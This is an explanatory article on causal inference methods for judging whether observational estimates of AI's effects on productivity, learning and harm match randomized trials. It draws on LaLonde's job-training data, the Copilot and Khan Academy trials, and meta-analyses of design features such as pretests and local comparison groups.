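# Checking observational estimates of AI uplift and harm against randomized benchmarks

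## What can go wrong when AI's effect is estimated without an experiment?

AI uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what they would have achieved without it. The achievement can be welcome, such as a programmer finishing tasks, or unwelcome, such as a novice making progress towards growing a pathogen. Questions about wellbeing involve the same comparison, such as whether talking to a chatbot makes someone lonelier than they would otherwise be. Researchers can estimate these effects with a randomized trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI. They can also use an observational study, in which people, firms or circumstances have already determined where AI is used, and the researcher works from data such as surveys, usage logs, adoption figures and incident reports. Most evidence about AI's effects in ordinary life is observational.

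The word "uplift" causes some confusion because organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that bad actors might get, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means improvement from one model version to the next. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "a misnomer" because not every trial finds that AI helps.

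### One worker, two outcomes

Suppose a worker has AI this week and finishes 13 tasks. Call that number Y₁, and call the number she would have finished without AI Y₀. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and her uplift is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two outcomes can be observed for any person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

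Comparing this week with last week, when she had no AI, doesn't fully solve the problem, because it assumes that the two weeks were otherwise alike. Holland points out that scientists routinely make this kind of assumption about laboratory equipment, as everyone does when flicking a light switch. The assumption is less plausible for people, who learn, tire and move between projects.

Holland's other solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ over a population equals the average Y₁ minus the average Y₀, so the first average can be estimated from people who work with AI and the second from people who work without it. This works only if the two groups would have done equally well under the same conditions. Randomization makes them comparable on average because a coin toss is unrelated to talent, motivation or the difficulty of someone's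 projects. The average result without AI then estimates how the people with AI would have done without it.

Random assignment balances the groups only on average. In a trial of ten people, coin flips may well put the best workers in one group. The likely size of that error shrinks as the trial grows, and statisticians can calculate it. When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, the resulting error does not shrink with more people, and statisticians can't calculate its size from the data alone.

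### Selection bias

Let D = 1 mark the people who adopted AI and D = 0 the people who did not, and let E[ ] stand for an average. An observational comparison subtracts the non-adopters' average from the adopters' average. Adding and subtracting one further quantity, what adopters would have achieved without AI, splits the result in two:

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

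In words:

observed difference = average effect on the treated + selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the observed difference between AI adopters and non-adopters that would exist even if nobody had used AI. In an invented example, adopters would finish 12 tasks a week without AI, non-adopters finish 8, and AI adds 1 task to an adopter's week. The observed difference is 5 tasks, of which 4 are due to selection bias.

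| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 12 (nobody sees this) | 13 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | (nobody sees this) |

A survey would find 13 tasks in one group and 8 in the other, a gap of 5. AI accounts for only 1 of those 5 tasks, and the other 4 were there before anyone installed it. An analyst who has only the two survey figures cannot distinguish this case from one in which the groups started level and AI added 5 tasks.

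Selection can make AI look worse than it is when less capable people are more likely to adopt it. In field experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, less experienced developers adopted more, as MIT Sloan reports. If the groups in the example are swapped, so that adopters are the ones who would finish 8 tasks a week alone, the survey would show 9 tasks for adopters and 12 for non-adopters. AI would then appear to reduce output by three tasks a week, though its true effect on adopters is still plus one. The textbook chapter *Observational studies* describes a well-known medical case of the same problem, in which doctors passed a catheter into the right side of critically ill patients' hearts to measure how well they were pumping. Of the patients who got the catheter, 32% survived for 180 days, against 37% of those who didn't, but the patients who got it were much sicker to begin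 with.

Differences between heavy and light users of AI may also come from their employers. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed workers at 66 large firms after a lottery gave half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside email, documents and meetings. The lottery's winners used it in 6.3% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm accounted for 25.6% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for 11.8%. A survey that compared heavy users with light users would therefore in good part be comparing employers, along with the training and management each provides. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that a firm that brings in AI while reorganising a department may credit the tool with the results of the reorganisation.

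One response is to compare people or things that have similar covariates, meaning measured characteristics. *Observational studies* gives the example of buildings with a green certificate, which earned about $3.15 more rent per square foot than others nearby. The certified buildings were also newer and of higher quality, and matching them with uncertified buildings of similar age and class cut the premium to $2.12. Matching corrects only for measured differences, so $2.12 could still be wrong if the buildings differ in other ways that affect rent. Estimates of AI's effect have the same problem, because a dataset on AI use is unlikely to record differences in motivation.

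When the question concerns everybody and not just adopters, a second source of bias is added to selection. *Unconfoundedness*, another textbook chapter, explains that it arises because effects differ between people. Suppose that half the workers in the example are adopters, who gain 1 task a week from AI, and that non-adopters would gain 3. The average effect across all workers is then 2. The observed gap is still 5, which is the sum of the average effect of 2, selection bias of 4, and minus 1 because adopters gain less than non-adopters would.

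### Four kinds of evidence and what each lacks

Self-reports of what AI did for people can be unreliable because respondents know roughly how long a job took with AI but must imagine how long it would have taken without it. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, cites a study of 252 physicians with AI note-taking software. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time documenting, but this belief was not associated overall with the measured change in documentation time.

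Usage logs record what people did with AI, often in great detail and without relying on anyone's memory. But a provider's stored conversations contain millions of instances of Y₁, the outcome with AI, and none of Y₀, the outcome without it, so the comparison has to come from somewhere else, usually someone's guess. Logs that also cover work done without AI avoid this problem. Dillon and colleagues used automatic logs from Microsoft's office software, which recorded emails, meetings and documents for workers with and without Copilot, before and after the lottery.

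Adoption data include people who don't use AI, but users and non-users chose which group to be in. When Macmillan Learning, a publisher of course materials, studied its own AI tutor in 72 college courses, each student decided independently whether to use it. A student who opens the tutor before a deadline may be more motivated than her classmates, or further behind, and her final grade reflects that as well as any help she got.

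Incident reports describe harms that involved AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and mental-health crises. They don't show how many people used AI, so a hundred reports could come from a thousand users or a hundred million. Even if we knew the number of users, we wouldn't know how many of the hundred cases would have happened without AI. The number of reports also depends on how much attention journalists and courts give these cases. A single well-documented incident can still show that a certain kind of harm is possible, which is enough for some decisions.

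### Access to AI, or use of it

Whether an estimate is biased depends on its estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate: which effect, on which outcome, for whom, and compared with what. For AI, the distinction that causes the most trouble is between the effect of having access to AI and the effect of using it.

The Copilot trial estimated both the effect of access and the effect of regular use. Across the 7,137 workers, those who received access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. For workers who used the tool in more than half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues put the saving at 3.6 hours, or 31%. They calculated the second figure by dividing the average saving by the share of recipients who became regular users because they were given access. That share was about 36 in 100, and 1.3 ÷ 0.36 is about 3.6. Comparing regular users with everyone else would have reintroduced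 self-selection, even inside a randomized trial. But the division assumes that the whole saving comes from those 36 in 100. If occasional users also save a little time, the calculation credits their savings to the regular users, and 3.6 is too high.

Which number to use for Copilot's effect depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for a department needs the first, because some licences will go unused. The second is for estimating what regular use does for the people who take it up. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found that licence holders spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, and users about half an hour less. They guessed that the long-run effect might fall between the two, as more people take up the tool but gain less from it than the early enthusiasts did.

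The choice of estimand also affects what a result implies for other schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor switched on. Assignment to the platform raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread that puts different tests on one scale) over a school year. The implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, the platform's founder, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 was "the number I want to anchor on". That estimate is legitimate, but it describes pupils who take part all year. A school that signs up should expect a gain closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD.

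What the AI is compared with matters just as much. The gains in Tennessee resembled those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor, so most of the effect may come from the maths practice rather than the AI. In the Copilot trial, workers in both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial estimates what Copilot adds for people who may already have a chatbot. Such differences probably explain part of a pattern that *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports across the literature: productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where an outside event rather than the researcher separates the groups. Laboratory participants typically do one task that suits AI and are told to use it, whereas people at work have a mix of tasks and choose when to use AI.

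All this complicates within-study comparisons, the obvious way to check observational evidence. They estimate the same effect with randomized and observational methods and treat the difference as bias. The estimates may differ because of selection, but also because one measures access to AI and the other measures use, or because the trial itself went wrong, for instance when people in the control group used AI anyway.

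### Why there is often no trial

Trials are expensive, mainly because they need people. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. One had wanted to study lawyers but used law students instead because lawyers' time cost too much. The Copilot trial was easier to arrange than most because each firm could buy only 300 licences, so allocating some of them by lottery didn't reduce the number of people who got one. One of Paskov's interviewees thought that companies could do the same whenever they release a product in stages.

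Models can also change before a study of them is finished. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, the experiments and the interpretation of results take weeks to months. That kind of study also requires someone to watch the participants at the bench, both for safety and to collect data. By the end, developers may have released a better model. Testing a new model on a fixed set of questions only requires running a program again, but testing what it does for people requires recruiting a new group of participants. Models can change during a study as well. An interviewee working on cybersecurity said that, after an update, a model began to refuse requests it had previously carried out, and the researchers could not go back to the old version.

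Ethics rules out some trials. Doctors who believed in the heart catheter would not assign it to critically ill patients at random, and few review boards would let a researcher assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot suspected of harming them. Researchers studying misuse cannot enrol the people of most interest, such as terrorists, so they substitute students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ.

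Randomized trials are usually too small to detect changes in rare outcomes. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Suppose that a chatbot doubles the yearly risk of some psychiatric crisis from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In a year-long trial of 5,000 people, half of them given the chatbot, the expected number of cases would be 0.5 in that group and 0.25 in the other, so the trial would probably miss the increase. Among ten million users, the same doubling would cause a thousand extra cases a year, which would appear only in health records and incident reports.

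## How does a within-study comparison measure bias?

A randomized control group shows how the treated people would have done, on average, without the treatment, which observational data don't show. After a trial, a researcher can therefore set aside the control group, estimate the effect again with the methods people use when they have no trial, and see how far the new estimate is from the trial's. The best-known attempt is LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), and economists have argued about its data ever since.

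### A job-training trial without its control group

The National Supported Work Demonstration operated at ten American sites in the mid-1970s. It took applications from women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts, and chance decided which of the qualified applicants got a place. The programme guaranteed those people a job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews that met often with a counsellor. The control group got nothing. In 1979, after the programme, women from the treated group earned $4,670 on average and control women $3,819, a gain of $851. For men the figures in 1978 were $5,976 and $5,090, a gain of $886. (All amounts are in 1982 dollars.)

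LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Evaluators of training programmes who had no trial did much the same at the time. But the men in the surveys were very unlike the trainees. In 1975 they earned about $19,000 in the PSID and $14,000 in the CPS, while the trainees earned about $3,000. Most of the men in the surveys were married, compared with 17% of the trainees.

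LaLonde's estimates for men, with the largest group from each survey, include these:

| Method | Randomized controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference-in-differences, 1975 to 1978 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
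| Adjusted for all covariates, including 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters when trainees are compared with the randomized controls, but it determines whether the programme appears to help or do harm when they are compared with the survey groups. Difference-in-differences, which compares the trainees' change in earnings with the survey group's, comes closest to the trial's estimate for men, but adding age to that calculation turns a gain of $425 into a loss of $749. An economist without the trial would have had no good reason to prefer either figure.

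For women, difference-in-differences was badly wrong in the other direction. With the PSID women as the comparison group, it put the gain at $3,097, more than three times the trial's figure. It overestimated the gain because it counted the women's recovery from a low point as an effect of the programme. Women could enter only if they were out of work and had been on welfare for most of the past three years, and some would have found jobs anyway. Earnings in the trial's control group, which LaLonde had set aside, rose by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979 without the programme, against $713 for the PSID women.

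LaLonde also tried narrower survey groups, such as men who were out of work in March 1976, and models with a second equation for who enters the programme. The two-equation models brought the estimates somewhat closer to the trial's, but the estimates remained imprecise and varied a great deal. LaLonde concluded that non-experimental evaluations of training programmes may contain large biases of unknown size.

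### The dispute over LaLonde's data

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba argued that the surveys did contain suitable comparisons, among thousands of unsuitable ones. They calculated each man's propensity score, which is the probability that someone with his characteristics belongs to the treated group. They then discarded survey men whose scores were lower than every trainee's and compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores. Very few survey men were suitable, and in one version 119 of the nearly 16,000 CPS men served as the comparisons for all 185 trainees.

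Dehejia and Wahba also thought that one year of past earnings was not enough, so they kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known. That left 62% of LaLonde's treated men and raised the trial's estimate from $886 to $1,794. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, suggest that the estimate may have risen because the men who remained had been unemployed longer. Dehejia and Wahba's preferred estimates ranged from $1,473 to $1,774, close enough to the new benchmark that the problem seemed solved.

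Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?*, re-examined the same programme and disagreed, finding that the estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the propensity score and which men were in the sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that researchers have to specify a separate propensity score for each combination of treated and comparison groups. A score that works for one sample may balance another badly, and on this view its failure there is weak evidence against the method. This is a fair defence of the technique, but it offers less reassurance to a researcher who has no trial, because a well-balanced score can still leave out whatever made people sign up.

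Imbens and Xu reran the exercise with ten estimators, several based on machine learning. They first trimmed the samples so that treated and untreated men covered the same range of characteristics, a condition called overlap. With the CPS men, the estimates then clustered around the trial's figure for the trimmed sample, $1,911. The estimates with the PSID men also clustered, but all were negative, while the trial's figure for that sample was $306. On LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings, most modern estimates were again negative. The close match that made Dehejia and Wahba's paper famous appears to be specific to their sample of trainees and the CPS.

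Even there, the match is less reassuring than it looks. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test, which applies the same methods to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before the training, so the true effect was zero. Every method gave a large negative estimate with both surveys, even after trimming. This doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot. But without a trial to consult, a researcher who saw that result would have had little reason to believe the matching estimate of about $1,700.

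In the untrimmed CPS sample, one of the new methods came close to the trial's result on average but made large errors for particular kinds of men. Its estimates for men with different characteristics ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, while estimates from the trial's own data ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817.

Dropping people who aren't comparable helps a great deal, as Dehejia and Wahba argued, and makes the choice of estimator matter much less. But Smith and Todd were right that Dehejia and Wahba's success did not carry over to neighbouring samples. LaLonde's main worry still stands, since agreement among methods shows only that they adjust for the same covariates in similar ways. Simulations don't easily solve the problem either. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, used artificial data modelled on the men in this programme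 to pick the estimator with the least bias, and did no better than picking at random, often worse.

### Two designs

Wong and Steiner (2018), in *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings*, distinguish within-study comparisons whose two arms are dependent from those whose arms are independent. LaLonde's is of the dependent kind, because the trial and the observational study share their treated people. Write T for the treated group's average outcome, C for the randomized control group's, and C* for the comparison group's after adjustment. Then:

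bias = (T − C*) − (T − C) = C − C*

The treated group's outcomes cancel out, so a researcher can run the comparison without them. The bias is the difference in outcomes between two untreated groups, one formed by random assignment and one not. For LaLonde's men, before any adjustment, C is $5,090 and C* is the PSID men's $21,542, which gives a bias of about −$16,450. This is the selection bias described in the previous section, but now the control group provides the missing number.

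The design needs only an existing trial and another source of untreated people, but C and C* may differ for reasons besides selection. LaLonde's trainees lived in a few places and reported their earnings to the programme's interviewers. The survey men came from all over the country, and the CPS file was matched to Social Security records. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in local labour markets or in how earnings were measured.

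The design with independent arms removes that problem by randomizing people twice. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, recruited 445 psychology students and used their month of birth to place 235 in a randomized experiment and 210 in a free-choice group. The experiment randomly assigned each student to a 15-minute lesson in either vocabulary or algebra. Students in the free-choice group picked their own lesson, and 131 picked vocabulary. Everyone attended the same sessions and took the same test afterwards, so the two arms differed only in whether students were randomly assigned to their lesson or chose it.

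The researchers had measured beforehand almost anything that might explain the choice: ability in both subjects, grades, personality, anxiety about maths, and how much each student liked maths and literature. The table shows how many more test points students who took the relevant lesson scored than those who took the other one, and the share of bias that each adjustment removed.

| | Maths test | Vocabulary test |
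|---|---|---|
| Randomized students | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students who chose, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Adjusted by regression on the measured covariates | 3.85 (84% removed) | 8.21 (94% removed) |
| Adjusted for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity only | 4.84 (17% removed) | 8.77 (30% removed) |

When people chose their own lesson, the estimated benefit of the maths lesson was a quarter too large. Ordinary regression removed most of the excess, about as much as propensity-score methods, which removed between 59% and 96%. Adjusting only for the demographic variables found in most datasets removed little. A researcher with only those variables would not have noticed the problem, because propensity scores built from them balanced the groups well on those same variables. The groups still differed on variables that such a researcher would not have collected, such as a preference for literature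 over maths, which predicted both the choice of lesson and the test scores.

These percentages are imprecise. The maths estimates of 4.01 and 5.01 have standard errors of 0.35 and 0.55, so the standard error of the one-point gap between them is about 0.65. The initial bias, which regression appeared to reduce by 84%, might have been near zero or twice as large as estimated. Shadish and colleagues call the evidence of a difference between the arms borderline.

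The statistician Jennifer Hill, in a comment published with the study, praised the design but questioned how widely its findings apply. Most programmes last months or years, people drop out of them, and the records are patchy. The design also requires a treatment that researchers can randomize, while observational methods matter most when they can't. The students also had little at stake, so their reasons for choosing a 15-minute lesson were probably simpler, and therefore easier to measure, than someone's reasons for entering a job programme or confiding in a chatbot every night.

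### What makes the comparison fair

A gap between two estimates counts as bias only if both are meant to measure the same effect. Suppose an observational study found that regular Copilot users saved 3.6 hours a week on email. The study would seem to be off by 2.3 hours if compared with the Copilot trial's estimate of 1.3 hours for access, but it exactly matches the trial's estimate for regular use. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* describes a subtler mismatch, which arises when some of the control group get the treatment anyway. The trial's estimate of the treatment's effect then covers only people who took it because they were randomly assigned to it, while an observational estimate covers everyone who took it, including people who would have got it anyway.

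The two studies also have to cover similar people. Hill's comment cites hormone therapy after menopause, which seemed to protect against heart disease in a large observational study of nurses and to cause it in a randomized trial. The nurses had gone through menopause more recently than the women in the trial, so the two studies partly measured effects in different kinds of patients, though critics took the conflicting results as proof that observational studies can't be trusted.

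Both estimates should also use the same outcome, measured in the same way over the same period. If a trial takes time savings from software logs and an observational study takes them from a questionnaire, the gap between the estimates includes errors in people's recall. The period matters more for AI than it did for job training, because comparing an observational study of this year's model with a trial of last year's would count the model's improvement as bias.

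The trial must be sound, because the method treats its estimate as the truth. In the job-training programme, 72% of the treated group and 68% of the controls completed the interview scheduled for the 27th month. If the missing controls were mostly people who had found good jobs, the trial overstated the benefit. LaLonde compared those who completed the interview with those who didn't, and judged that any bias was probably small. In trials of AI, a more likely problem is that people in the control group use the treatment without saying so. This pulls the trial's estimate towards zero, which makes a correct observational estimate look inflated.

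The observational study should be done as carefully as the trial. Comparing an excellent trial with a careless observational study shows only that the observational study was careless. LaLonde's survey comparison groups look crude now, but they fairly represented what evaluators were doing at the time.

Finally, whoever analyses the observational data should not know the randomized answer. LaLonde's results for men include 42 estimates, from seven estimators and six comparison groups. One of them, the simple difference in earnings between the trainees and a small group of jobless PSID men, is $697, less than $200 from the benchmark. An analyst who knew the benchmark could choose that estimate and justify it afterwards without intending to cheat. To prevent this, the analyst should receive the data without the control group and commit to an estimate before seeing the trial's result. Few of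 the people who have reanalysed LaLonde's data since 1986 can have been unaware of the benchmark, because every paper on the subject reports it.

### How close is close enough?

The benchmark is also an estimate and has sampling error. The trial's estimate for men, $886, has a standard error of $476, so its 95% interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. Several of the observational estimates that differ from $886 fall inside that range.

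An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a trial finds that an AI tutor raises test scores by 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.08, and an observational study of different pupils finds 0.32 SD, with a standard error of 0.05. The gap is 0.12. Because the samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.08² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.094

The 95% interval for the gap is therefore 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.094, or about −0.06 to 0.30. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the two methods disagree. Suppose the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a bias of up to 0.10 SD in either direction. The interval extends well past 0.10, so the data don't show agreement either. The observational estimate might be almost exactly right or more than double the true effect.

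More observational data would not be enough to measure the bias precisely. Even if the observational study had no sampling error and its estimate equaled the trial's exactly, the trial's standard error alone would give the gap an interval of about ±0.16. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take roughly two and a half times as many pupils in the trial.

When the two studies share a treated group, as LaLonde's did, chance variation in that group's outcomes affects both estimates equally and cancels out of the gap between them. Combining the two standard errors as if the samples were independent would usually overstate the uncertainty, so the analyst should calculate the standard error of C − C* directly.

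Many comparisons have simply checked whether both estimates are statistically significant and point the same way. The estimates in the tutor example pass this test, even though the gap between them could be as large as 0.30 SD. Identical estimates can also fail it. The trial's estimate of $886 is not quite significant at the 5% level, but an observational estimate of $886 with a standard error of $400 would be, so the two would count as disagreeing. Even perfect copies of one experiment often fail the test. If each copy has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it 64% of the time and both will miss it 4% of the time, so they will agree on whether the effect is significant in only 68% of cases.

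Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, recommend combining the ordinary test for a difference with an equivalence test, which asks whether the gap is small enough to ignore. Together the two tests allow four verdicts, illustrated here with invented intervals and a tolerance of 0.10 SD:

| 95% interval for the gap | Verdict |
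|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.07 | The methods agree, within the tolerance |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | They differ, but by too little to matter |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | They disagree |
| −0.06 to 0.30 | The data cannot tell |

(An equivalence test usually uses the 90% interval, which is a little narrower. For the tutor it runs from about −0.04 to 0.28, and the verdict is the same.)

Imbens and Xu's result for the PSID men after trimming belongs in the bottom row. All the observational estimates were negative and the trial's estimate was positive, but the standard errors were so large that the differences were not statistically significant.

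Whether the observational and randomized estimates agree depends on the tolerance, which is the largest gap between them that researchers will accept. Researchers have to base the tolerance on the decision at stake, since statistical methods can't determine it, and they should set it before they see the gap. For a training programme that raises earnings by $886 a year, a tolerance of $1,000 would be useless, because an estimate of no effect would count as agreement.

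## Which design features bring observational estimates close to experimental ones?

Early within-study comparisons, which used LaLonde's job-training data, were discouraging. Researchers have since run them on dozens of other programmes, and many of the observational estimates came close to the trial's. In 2021 Jelena Zurovac, Thomas Cook and colleagues pooled 39 comparisons from 25 trial datasets to find out what the accurate observational studies had in common. They recorded whether each estimate used a pretest (a measure of the outcome taken before treatment began) and whether it used a local comparison group (untreated people from the same setting as the treated ones, such as the same school district). They also recorded whether it adjusted for rich covariates, which had to cover at least four domains from a list that included demographics, education, income and family circumstances,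 health, and behaviour or motivation. These three features, each present or absent, give eight possible designs.

### How each feature removes bias

A pretest measures the gap between the groups just before treatment starts, while selection bias can still be observed. In the earlier example of AI adopters, records from the month before anyone adopted would show a gap of 4 tasks a week if both groups were already working at their usual rates. Subtracting that from the observed gap of 5 leaves the true effect of 1. The analyst doesn't need to know why adopters were ahead, because talent, motivation and good managers raised their output before adoption as well as after. This is probably why, according to *Can Quasi-Experimental Evaluations That Rely on State Longitudinal Data Systems* (2023), comparisons in education have found the pretest to be the most important covariate.

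Pretests fail when the groups were about to change at different rates, as with the women in LaLonde's data, whose earnings were recovering from a low point. Luck in the pretest also causes trouble. If adopters' usual output is higher, and the analyst adjusts for a single noisy measure of it by regression, some of the bias survives:

remaining bias = (1 − reliability) × gap between the groups

Reliability is the share of the pretest's variation within each group that comes from lasting differences between people rather than luck. With a reliability of 0.8, regression removes 3.2 tasks of the 4-task gap and leaves 0.8, so AI appears to add 1.8 tasks a week when it really adds 1. With a reliability of 0.5, which is conceivable for one week's task count, the apparent effect is 3. Averaging several months of output makes the pretest more reliable. Difference-in-differences avoids the problem by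 subtracting the whole gap, but it depends on the gap staying constant.

A local comparison group removes differences between places, such as wages, school policies or the way officials collect the data. Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong describe an evaluation of American welfare-to-work programmes in which researchers compared a trial's control group at one welfare office with people at another. When both offices were in the same city, the groups' later earnings were similar in Oklahoma City, Detroit and Riverside, and differed reliably only in Portland, the smallest of the four sites. When the offices were in different cities or states, the groups' earnings differed, and ten kinds of statistical analysis failed to remove the bias.

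That was an easy test of local comparison, though, because the people at the other office were the control group of a trial and had not turned the programme down. In an ordinary observational study, untreated neighbours have often turned it down, and a local comparison does not correct for the difference between people who sign up and people next door who don't.

Rich covariates address that difference if they include people's reasons for signing up, such as how much students liked maths in the experiment by Shadish and colleagues. Counting domains measures the covariates' breadth but not their relevance. A dataset with age, schooling, income and population density covers four domains and would count as rich even if none of the four reflected why people joined the programme.

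### What the 39 comparisons found

The table gives results for single hypotheses, such as a programme's effect on reading scores. Each estimate of bias is the observational result minus the trial's, averaged over variations such as subgroups. The last two columns give estimates from two statistical models of the chance that the bias for another hypothesis would be smaller than 0.10 SD in either direction.

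| Features | Estimates | Average raw bias (SD) | Spread (SD) | Chance, Bayesian model | Chance, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | −0.34 | 0.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Rich covariates | 8 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 19 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 38% | 46% |
| Pretest | 26 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 55% | 63% |
| Local group, rich covariates | 7 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 47% | 21% |
| Pretest, rich covariates | 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 61% | 99% |
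| Pretest, local group | 17 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 17 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 69% | 99% |

The pretest brings observational estimates closer to experimental ones than either of the other features does. On its own, it brings the average bias to zero and the spread to 0.15, about a quarter of the spread with no features. But a single study can still be biased, because biases in opposite directions cancel out only across many studies. Individual estimates of bias ran from −0.29 to 0.33 SD with the pretest alone, and from −0.12 to 0.09 SD with all three features.

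Adding a feature does not always help. Rich covariates and a local group together had a larger spread than a local group alone, and the chance of a small bias in the non-Bayesian model fell from 46% to 21%. Adding rich covariates to a pretest also raised the raw spread. Measuring more about people is unlikely to have made these studies worse. Only three studies used a local group and rich covariates without a pretest, so one odd result could have changed the figures for that combination.

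The two models' estimates differ mainly because the non-Bayesian model estimates each design's bias separately, while the Bayesian model assumes that designs with shared features have similar biases and pulls their estimates towards each other. This makes the worst design look better, and the best design look worse, than it would from its own data alone. The Bayesian model also allows for more uncertainty, including about how much bias varies within and between studies, which widens the range of its predictions for future studies.

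The Bayesian figures seem the better guide for work in a new field. The other model gives studies with a pretest and rich covariates a 99% chance of a small bias, although the raw biases for that design ran from −0.10 to 0.49 SD. The largest may be mostly sampling error, but it is hard to be 99% sure of that from ten estimates. Pulling estimates together has its own drawback, since it can carry bias from one design's studies into another's results.

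Both models describe the same 39 comparisons, and 24 of those concern school achievement. Different studies also fill different rows. If studies of job training tended to have few features and studies of schools tended to have many, the table would partly be comparing job training with schools. Cook and another group of colleagues dealt with this by running six new comparisons, each of which included all eight designs. The pattern was much the same, and with all three features the chance of a bias under 0.10 SD for a single hypothesis was at least 90% in both kinds of model. Brown, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Combining a Local Comparison Group, a Pretest Measure, and Rich Covariates*, also tested all eight designs against one trial. Combining the three features was enough to eliminate the bias, but some designs with fewer features managed it too. (These results are not entirely independent,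 because all four of that paper's authors also worked on the six comparisons.)

Even a bias of 0.10 SD is too large for some questions. It exceeds the gain from being assigned to Khan Academy in the Tennessee trial.

### More evidence from schools

In *Lurking inferential monsters?*, Weidmann and Miratrix (2019) studied 14 programmes in English primary schools, ranging from chess lessons to free breakfasts. For each programme, they compared the trial's control schools with schools that had never been in such a trial, using national tests that nearly all pupils take at the end of primary school. Before adjustment, the bias averaged −0.15 SD, enough to make a useful programme look harmful. They then matched each control school with a similar school, using earlier test results and detailed data on pupils, staffing, budgets and neighbourhoods. The average bias fell to −0.01 SD. After allowing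 for sampling error, they estimated the typical size of the bias at 0.03 SD, and none of their 42 estimates was above 0.11 SD.

The researchers chose the matching method before producing these estimates, except for the chess trial, where they had already tried several methods. The comparison schools came from all over England, so a local comparison group wasn't necessary here. One likely reason is that all the schools use the same tests and report to the same database, which removes the measurement differences that affected LaLonde's comparisons.

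The results are less encouraging for cases where individuals choose for themselves. Schools sign up for programmes like these because a head teacher thinks they would help, and the head teacher's reasons may have little to do with how fast pupils would learn without the programme. A worker who decides to try AI knows much more about her own prospects. Weidmann and Miratrix warn that their findings may not carry over easily to other settings or to more radical changes in schools.

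A review of earlier work includes two cases in which a design feature was missing. An observational analysis of smaller classes in Tennessee had no pretest, and its average bias was 0.17 SD. Another programme had gone to the worst-performing schools in the area, so there were no comparable untreated schools to match them with, and more covariates would not have helped.

### When researchers know how people got the treatment

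In their 2008 review, Cook, Shadish and Wong examined 12 within-study comparisons and judged that eight of the observational estimates were reasonably close to the experimental ones. Two more were close only in some analyses, and two were not close. The close estimates came from three kinds of studies: those that assigned treatment by a cutoff, those that matched whole groups on a pretest, and those where the researchers knew why people had been treated and had measured those reasons.

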